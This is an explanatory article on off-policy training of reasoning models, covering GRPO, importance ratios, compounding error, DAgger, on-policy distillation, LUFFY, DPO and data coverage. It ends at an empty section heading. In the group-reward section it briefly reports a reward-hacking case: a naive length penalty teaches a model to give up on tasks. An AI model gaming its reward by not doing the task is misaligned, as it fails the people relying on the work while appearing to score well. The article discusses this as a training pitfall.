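# Distribution shift in off-policy learning for reasoning models, and what it means for reliability in use

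## Reasoning-model training and the meaning of off-policy

Off-policy learning is machine learning in which a system learns from choices that it would not itself have made with the same frequency. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for the results. It now applies to much of the training of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before an answer. Much of the text that these models learn from comes from other sources, such as another model or an older copy of the same one. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that a system learned from and the data that it later faces. Off-policy training creates one from the start, and public use adds another. How much either shift makes the finished model less reliable is still partly an open question.

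### How developers build a reasoning model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The resulting base model has learned many facts but is poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then produces unrelated text about internet gambling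 law and calendar facts.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller, better set of texts, made up of questions with good answers and, for a reasoning model, full worked solutions. It is now less distinct from pretraining because developers include worked reasoning in the training data before fine-tuning begins. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says it is unclear whether any base model with almost no step-by-step ability still exists.

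In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the program matched final answers or ran code, and also checked the format. Checking has since become more elaborate. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of them, an AI agent judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed.

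In practice, developers alternate between the methods. DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 in four stages: supervised tuning on a starter set, reinforcement learning, supervised tuning on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning. The 800,000 samples combined the best of the model's own answers with material unrelated to reasoning. For several 2026 models, developers add a stage in which they train specialists in separate domains and then distil them into one student. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among these models.

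### Rewarding a group of answers

In reinforcement learning for language models, a *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the text so far. That text is the *prefix*, which consists of the question, everything the model has written since, and the output of any tools it has called. A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt at a task, including reasoning, tool calls and answer. Its *reward* is its score, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Its *advantage* is how much higher its reward is than a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same question.

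Most training of this kind follows a policy gradient, a rule for turning scores into weight changes. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook, boils it down to a product of two factors:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | prefix)

Here π is the policy and A is the advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(token | prefix) is the direction to move the weights to make the token more probable after the prefix. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

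The methods differ mainly in how they get A. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each rollout with others on the same question:

A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

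If four rollouts for the question "What is 17 × 24?" end in 408, 418, 398 and 418, only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If one of the rollouts ending in 418 correctly wrote 17 × 20 = 340 but then got 17 × 4 wrong, the update makes both the correct step and the mistake less probable. Training relies on the correct step appearing in right answers often enough to offset this. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

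The full method also limits how much a single update can gain from moving a token's probability and penalises distance from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question rather than four.

The update optimises the reward as written, even if the developer intended something else. The American company Reflection AI penalised its model Beam for unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, says in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) that a model trained with a naive penalty of this sort "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than solving it.

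### Behaviour policy, learned policy and the importance ratio

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the training text. The *learned policy* is the one whose weights the update changes. Training is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) classes pretraining and supervised tuning as off-policy, because they fit the model to a fixed outside dataset, and reinforcement learning as on-policy, because the model learns from its own generations. This distinction holds as a first approximation, but in practice reinforcement learning can become off-policy too. GRPO draws its rollouts from an "old" policy, a copy of the weights from before the update, which *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) therefore calls the behaviour policy. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch of rollouts, so the old copy and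 the learned policy were still the same when the update began. A second update on the same batch trains the model on text generated by a slightly different version of it.

The standard repair is to reweight the data. Write π for the learned policy, μ for the behaviour policy, y for a rollout and f(y) for any quantity of interest, such as the reward. Summing over all possible rollouts,

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) ÷ μ(y)] × f(y)

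This is the importance-sampling identity, which is exact because μ(y) cancels. The left side is the average of f over rollouts from the learned policy. The right side is an average over rollouts from the behaviour policy, with each value of f multiplied by the rollout's *importance ratio*, π(y) ÷ μ(y). According to *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), GRPO takes its rollouts from the old policy and uses these ratios as weights to approximate the update that fresh rollouts would have given.

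The multiplication question shows the arithmetic, if one ignores the reasoning and treats each answer as a single choice between right and wrong. Say the behaviour policy was right 25% of the time and the learned policy has since improved to 40%. A right answer then has a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6, and a wrong one 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The four old rollouts, one right and three wrong, give a reweighted average reward of (1.6 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.40. That is the learned policy's success rate, and nobody had to run the learned policy to find it. (Real samples would hit the figure only on average.)

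The identity holds only if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every rollout that the learned policy might produce and that affects the average. Weighting cannot make up for a rollout that could never have appeared in the data. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data contain the outputs that the learned policy will produce.

A language model's probability for a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio between two policies' probabilities for a rollout is the product of their token ratios. If the behaviour policy gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the learned policy gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the token ratios are 1.2, 0.75 and 1, and their product is 0.9. Over thousands of tokens, the product can become huge or shrink to almost nothing. This makes the exact correction very noisy, so developers use biased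 shortcuts instead.

### Why a new policy meets new prefixes

GRPO applies the ratios one token at a time. Each ratio compares the two policies at a given prefix but does not correct for how often each policy would have reached that prefix. This matters because each token a language model generates becomes part of the prefix for the next one.

Suppose an old policy made 100 attempts at an algebra problem and began 10 of them by factoring. After some training, the learned policy would begin about 60 in 100 that way. The stored data still contain only 10 examples of what comes after factoring, and most of the stored text continues from openings that the model now uses less often. Some prefixes may be missing entirely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how R1-Zero began to interrupt itself during training with phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider". Rollouts collected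 before then may contain few examples of how to continue after such an interruption.

*DeepSeekMath* includes an experiment that isolates the effect fairly well. Both arms trained a model only on sampled solutions with correct answers. One arm sampled the solutions once, from the initial model, and the other kept sampling them from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, when the changing model still wrote much like the original. Later, as its text moved away from the original's, fresh sampling did clearly better on both benchmarks. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems, but the argument about prefixes predicts its timing.

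### Three distributions

Discussions of distribution shift in reasoning models easily run together three things that need separate names.

- The **data distribution** is what the training text came from: a set of questions, plus whichever behaviour policy answered them.
- The **learned policy's distribution** is what the model with its present weights would write on the training questions. It changes with every update.
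- The **deployment distribution** is what the finished model meets in use: requests from users, documents and tool outputs that nobody chose for training, and the model's own text in response to all of these.

"Off-policy" refers to the gap between the distribution of the training data and that of the learned policy. A *deployment shift* is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of real use. Training on fresh rollouts can close the off-policy gap completely without changing the deployment shift. For example, a model trained only on its own fresh attempts at contest mathematics is on-policy but may still be unreliable at repairing a company's spreadsheets.

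The importance ratio does not transfer to deployment either. Developers can usually compute it during training because they have both policies and can read the probability each assigns to a token. Nobody has a comparable formula for the probability that a user will send a particular request.

Training can still improve performance on kinds of questions it did not include. *DeepSeekMath* restricted reinforcement learning to questions related to two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and the model improved on every benchmark tested, including those outside the two collections. This shows transfer only to similar tasks, since the other benchmarks also consisted of mathematics problems with known answers.

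### Why developers use off-policy data

If fresh rollouts are better, the obvious course is to use nothing else. The obstacle is their cost, which has grown with reinforcement learning itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI scaled up that stage by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. As late as June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis could still describe the laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. By December 2026 the order had reversed. Lambert compares the two stages for three models, in hours of processor (GPU) time:

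| Model | Release | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

The models ran on different chips, so only the ratios can be compared across rows. The ratios also overstate how much computation reinforcement learning does, because it spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less fully. Lambert also reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI, taken together, divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training rise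 from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections from outside the companies, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact shares.

For Beam's run, Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, Marshall reports. That works out at up to about four GPU-minutes per rollout, including training. Because each rollout takes so much compute, a developer has good reason to take several updates from it. The published GRPO algorithm has a loop for doing so, in which every pass after the first is off-policy.

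Speed is another reason to train off-policy. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so in a strictly on-policy system, processors that finish early must sit idle until the slowest rollout ends. SemiAnalysis judges that this wastes too much compute to be practical at scale, so large runs keep generating text while the weights are being updated, and train on slightly out-of-date samples.

Using recorded text takes even less compute. According to the figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create the supervised data for R1 and roughly 142,000 to train R1-Zero and R1. Developers can also reuse a stored set of solutions to train any number of later models. When a model fails every attempt at a question, all its advantages are zero, however many rollouts the developer runs, but a worked solution from a stronger model still gives it a correct example to learn from.

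## Imitating recorded reasoning

A worked solution by a person or a stronger model is the simplest kind of off-policy data, since the policy being trained did not write it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy π to make the author's tokens more probable by minimising the sum of log(1 ÷ π(token | prefix)) over all of them. When the author is a model, practitioners call the method distillation, the author the *teacher* and the model being trained the *student*.

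In this training, the student only continues prefixes written by the author, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it is multiplying 17 by 24 and writes 17 × 4 = 78. The next prefix contains a false line, and a careful author's solutions contain few examples of how to continue after one. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. It can lead to *compounding error*, in which one mistake produces an unfamiliar prefix and so makes the next mistake more likely.

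### How errors compound

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly an imitator's mistakes can accumulate, in a result that applies to robots and game players as well as to text. Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured in states the expert visits, on a task of T steps. It can slip at any step, and a slip may lead to a state the expert never visited, where training gives no guarantee of how the learner will behave. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, so the expected number of extra mistakes can grow as T²ε.

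*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do grow this way. It amounts to copying a yes-or-no value down a line, where one slip makes every later copy wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, about 4.7 entries are wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if slips did not carry over.

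Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every state that the learner reached, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, the learner retrains on everything, and the process returns to step 2.

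The extra cost is then at most roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This bound is linear in T if u stays constant. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree.

This bound has two limitations. Its ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, which may be higher than in the expert's. And u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A good mathematician who takes over after an arithmetic slip can find and fix it, but a deleted file may be impossible to restore. If a wrong step ruins everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound again grows quadratically in T.

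A reasoning model's reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the number of wrong steps matters less than whether the model recovers from them. Suppose each step independently has a 0.1% chance of an error from which the model never recovers. The probability that a solution contains no such error is about 90% at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000 steps (0.999^1000), and 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 steps.

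### Why length need not be fatal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and others have used this arithmetic to argue that language models must fail on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, while most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context. If only 50 of the 1,000 steps can go wrong, the same 0.1% error rate at each leaves 95% of solutions free of errors.

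The rate of unrecoverable errors also depends heavily on how often the model repairs its mistakes. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten has an unrecoverable rate of 0.01%, and about 90% of its 1,000-step solutions contain no unrecoverable error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested for repair by planting errors in models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, including models not advertised as trained to do so, but all except DeepSeek-R1 still lost meaningful accuracy. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the loss is probably out of date. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to notice than its own.

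Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go after the quadratic bound directly. (Behaviour cloning is the general name for supervised imitation.) For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that

expert's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest total reward a solution can earn, n the number of recorded solutions, |Π| the number of policies the student could become, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear.

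Token probabilities multiply, so minimising the summed log loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded solutions, taken whole, most probable. A standard statistical bound then limits how often student and expert differ anywhere in a solution, and this bound shrinks with n regardless of solution length. It applies to both the student's and the expert's prefixes, because the two write the same text until they first disagree. If the expert varies its solutions, as a language model does, the gap shrinks only with the square root of n, but it still doesn't depend on length as long as R is fixed.

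This is compatible with the 37% figure. A student with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step still fails most 1,000-step problems, but the theorem implies that reducing the whole-solution error does not necessarily take more recorded solutions when the solutions are longer.

The result requires a bounded total reward, which a right-or-wrong final answer provides, and weights shared across steps, which language models have. It also assumes that the student can represent the expert exactly, which is more doubtful. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, students imitating a stick figure that walks or an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks, but students learning to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings. The paper suggests that this was because longer strings required a more complex expert.

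A small student generally cannot represent a large teacher. Solution length then matters again, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025). Even when some available student is close to the teacher over whole solutions, next-token training can pick one whose squared distance from the teacher is larger by a factor proportional to the length. The paper also proves that every objective that adds up losses step by step, including those of DAgger-style methods, has this problem in the worst case. Asking the teacher about the student's own prefixes therefore does not fully solve the problem when the student is too small.

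Letting the student query the teacher at the student's own prefixes does help if the teacher is unreliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher that follows a good policy but does something else with probability η at each step. Once η exceeds about 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the number of recordings the student needs to match the good policy grows exponentially with T, because error-free recordings become rare. With η at 0.1%, about 37% of 1,000-step recordings contain no errors, but at 1% only 1 in 23,000 do. If the student can query the teacher at its own prefixes, the requirement grows only polynomially. Experimental results on modular addition and GSM8K were consistent with this. Training on the student's own text worked clearly better than training on recordings when the teacher was noisy, and the two performed similarly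 when it was not.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation brings DAgger's idea to language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives a simple version:

1. The developer picks a teacher and freezes its weights, so that the student's target stays put and training remains stable.
2. The student writes rollouts, as in reinforcement learning.
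3. The teacher reads each rollout and returns the probability that it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself, so one pass per rollout is enough.
4. Each token receives the advantage log π_teacher − log π_student, and an ordinary policy-gradient update follows.

If the student gave a token 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is log(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or −2.3, and the update makes the token less probable. The advantage is +1.1 for a token that the student gave 20% and the teacher gives 60%, so that token becomes more probable. On average, these updates reduce the *reverse KL divergence*, Σ π_student × log(π_student ÷ π_teacher), which is zero when the two policies are identical.

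GRPO gives every token of a wrong rollout the same negative advantage. In the multiplication example, a good teacher would leave 17 × 20 = 340 alone, penalize the 78, and barely penalize the final 418, since it follows from the earlier error. Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases but barely penalized the wrong final answer.

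The main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts with recorded solutions brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard contest problems. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. By extending the supervised learning curve, the company estimated that supervised training alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less compute than supervised training if the recorded solutions already existed, and 30 times less if the teacher had to write them first. Both factors are rough because they depend on the extrapolated curve.

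Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported a similar contrast, which the company set out to replicate. The team's model scored 55.0% on the same test after supervised training. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Another of the company's experiments suggests that much of this benefit comes from the detailed feedback. The company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for the model it had started from. The student matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had needed. Both methods trained on the learner's own text, so the source of the text cannot explain the difference. Reinforcement learning had to find a good strategy from one score per rollout, while the student only had to copy that strategy,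 with a score on every token.

### How much the student's own prefixes matter

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the factors more cleanly. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence, and held the rest fixed. *Forward* KL, Σ π_teacher × log(π_teacher ÷ π_student), weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Across tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% whoever wrote the text. Reverse KL gave 35% to 72% and did better on the student's text.

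The gradients explain at least part of this. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, and the teacher gives the first 60% while the student gives it 0.1%. Forward KL raises the student's score for that token with a gradient equal to the difference, about 0.6. Reverse KL scales its gradient by the student's own probability, which leaves about 0.007, some 80 times less. Such gaps are more likely in text the student would not have written, so reverse KL works best on the student's own text. Even there, it is slow to teach a token the student almost never uses.

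The study still found one advantage in training students on their own prefixes. Under both kinds of KL, these students generalised better on harder variants of the arithmetic task, although the advantage did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning. The results are enough to refute the claim that on-policy text is always better. But the students had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large models whose reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens, where compounding error should matter most.

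In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted on-policy distillation to competition problems that the student was failing, where correction would be most useful. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they tried, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, even though the student kept moving closer to the teacher as measured by KL divergence. Their explanation is that the method works when most of the student's prefixes are correct. On a wrong prefix, the teacher's probabilities may describe how to continue the mistake rather than how to recover from it, as DAgger's expert is expected to do.

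*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists known failures, including teacher guidance that weakens on long student prefixes, instability that starts at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones, and unreliable scores that can reinforce repetitive text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that even a higher-scoring teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

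### Several specialist teachers

Developers of large models now use on-policy distillation mainly to merge domain specialists into one student, because reinforcement learning on many domains at once tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. Each of the student's rollouts goes to the specialist in its subject, which acts as the teacher.

Xiaomi did this for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the advantage of a token is the teacher's log ratio plus a weighted reward for the outcome:

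A = log(π_teacher ÷ π_student) + α × A_outcome

The second term lets the student improve on its teacher where the teacher is wrong. Where no specialist was better, the student's own earlier version served as the teacher. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
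| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks in the full comparison, mostly by small margins. It clearly failed on BrowseComp, where it closed about a third of the gap. BrowseComp was also the only benchmark whose best teacher came from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but one benchmark is too few to establish that this caused the failure.

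DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The objective in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one per teacher. The simple version of this method uses only the probabilities of the token the student sampled. DeepSeek found that this made the gradients noisy and training often unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these would take over 100,000 numbers per position for each teacher, which is too many. DeepSeek therefore saves the much smaller output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities during training.

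There is no standard recipe for combining several teachers. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a smaller engineering model with four teachers, uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the remaining tokens into one category. Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds a frozen copy of the student to the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this copy as an anchor for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), all such systems must decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it, and what to do when two domains call for conflicting behaviour.

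### Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning

A developer can also use recorded solutions directly in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known scheme, LUFFY. For each question, the training group contains seven of the student's own rollouts and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY computes the advantage as reward minus group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the student's attempts fail, the mean is 1/8, so the R1 solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The R1 solution to each question therefore has less influence as the student gets better at that question.

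The importance ratio is harder to handle, because R1 splits text into different tokens than the student does and public datasets do not include R1's probabilities. LUFFY sets R1's probability to 1, which gives up the exact correction and makes the weight on each token the student's own probability for it. A familiar token at 90% gets a weight of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one at 1% gets 0.01, although the unfamiliar token is more likely to be worth learning. In tests, the student quickly began producing near-deterministic text and stopped exploring.

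LUFFY fixes this by passing the ratio x through the function x ÷ (x + 0.1). The token at 90% then has an effective weight of 0.09 and the token at 1% has 0.083, so the two count about equally.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the student's own rollouts averaged 45.5, supervised training alone 44.1, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning 48.2. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the software Yan and colleagues used for supervised training contained bugs, and that the baseline for a rival mixed method was trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate. It finds that with these faults corrected, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning does better than the mixed methods. LUFFY's 1.9-point lead over that sequence is therefore weak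 evidence for mixing the two kinds of data in one update.

The bugs do not affect another of LUFFY's results, which involved no supervised baseline. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own rollouts on a set of hard problems, almost none of them earned a reward, and its training reward fell to zero. With one R1 solution per question, its training reward rose steadily.

Outside solutions matter most when a model rarely solves a problem on its own. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 rollouts contains a success about 6% of the time, and reinforcement learning can slowly build on that. At one success in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.006%. On-policy distillation offers little help here, because the teacher scores only what the student wrote, which lacks the needed step. Supervised training on a recorded solution that contains the step raises the step's probability, however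 small it was. Thinking Machines Lab likewise describes supervised training as adding new tokens to what the student might write, and on-policy distillation as then selecting among them.

Training on outside text is most clearly useful when a model lacks facts. Qwen3-8B could answer only 18% of questions about a company's internal documents, which it had never seen, and it could not have learned the missing information from its own rollouts, however many it generated. Supervised training on the documents raised the score to 43%, but the model lost some earlier skills.

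## Learning from a fixed set of scored answers

A teacher's solutions are mostly worth copying, but many stored collections also contain bad answers, and a developer would like to learn from both kinds. *Offline reinforcement learning* does this without drawing new samples. The behaviour policy μ generated the answers earlier, a person or program scored them, and the learned policy π trains on the scored answers. The developer can use old attempts, human comparisons or another model's failures. However, nobody scores the new answers that the model becomes more likely to give as it trains.

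### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known offline method, DPO. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Unlike the older approach, DPO doesn't require fitting a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, or running reinforcement learning against it.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Suppose the goal is a high reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The best policy is then

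π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π* ÷ π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO puts the learned policy in place of π* and minimises

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺) ÷ π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) ÷ π_ref(y⁻)])

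Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts a difference in reward into the predicted chance that a person prefers y⁺.

The formula does not depend on who wrote the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage when the data come from another model, but notes that no theorem links a lower loss to a higher reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* itself left open the question of how well the trained policy generalises outside its data.

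### Coverage

Coverage, the extent to which the data contain the learned policy's outputs, has an exact form. In the definition that Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use, μ covers π with constant C if

π(y | x) ÷ μ(y | x) ≤ C for every question x and answer y

If no answer is more than C times as likely under the learned policy as under the behaviour policy, an error that averages ε over the behaviour policy's answers averages at most Cε over the learned policy's. With C = 10, the average error can grow at most tenfold. If the learned policy writes something that the behaviour policy never would, no finite C exists, and a small average error on the data doesn't limit the average error on the learned policy's answers.

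Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question that has three possible answers. The reference policy, which generated the data, gives answers 1 and 2 but never answer 3, so no pair in the data compares answer 3 with another answer. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of paired answers. A policy that gives the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 6%, 3% and 91% of the time, because answer 1 is twice as likely as answer 2 in both.

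The problem remains even if DPO gets the rewards of answers 1 and 2 almost exactly right. Underrating both slightly leaves some probability over for answer 3, and the KL penalty for an answer that the reference never gives is infinite. (A real language model gives every text some tiny probability, so the penalty would be finite, though perhaps very large.)

Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the learned policy, so the KL penalty applies to answer 3 if it starts to appear. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, provided that C holds for every possible policy. Here ε is DPO's mean squared reward error on the reference policy's answers. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, C need only hold for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This C can still be very large,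 but it is never larger than DPO's.

DPO's condition is unrealistic for long answers if taken literally. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10^−5000 or less, and C must be at least 10^5000. DPO works as well as it does because networks generalise from the answers they have seen. In another example from the same paper, the model represents answer 2 as halfway between answers 1 and 3. If training doubles the odds of answer 2 over answer 1, it also doubles the odds of answer 3 over answer 2. Starting from a third each, the probabilities become 14%, 29% and 57%. Both answers in the data have lost probability to one that nobody scored. This is the right outcome if answer 3 is the best, but the data don't show whether it is.

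Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unscored samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference was 49, against 69 for DPO. In mathematics, the two methods performed about the same. After training on general chat data, Llama-3-8B scored 73.8 on GSM8K with HyPO and 73.6 with DPO, both about a point below its score before that training.

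A single unusual answer can make C very large. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum with the share of a good policy's answers that are at least N times as likely under that policy as under the model. If this share is 5% at N = 64, then drawing roughly 64 samples from the model and keeping the best falls short of the good policy by something like 5 percentage points. The paper proves that a small share is necessary and sufficient for this best-of-N sampling to succeed. In its graph-reasoning experiments, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not always the best one to sample from.

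*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more data preference learning can need if it never resamples. In the worst case, any method that learns only from comparisons between the initial policy's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to C ÷ ε², where C is a related coverage constant and ε is the remaining error. On-policy DPO draws a new batch from the updated model in each round and needs about C × log(1 ÷ ε) comparisons, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much data offline but only twice as much on-policy. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and accurate feedback in every round. The offline result is also a worst case for data from a poorly placed policy, and the paper shows that a sampler designed in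 advance to cover the informative answers can converge in two rounds.

### Why bad answers are dangerous offline

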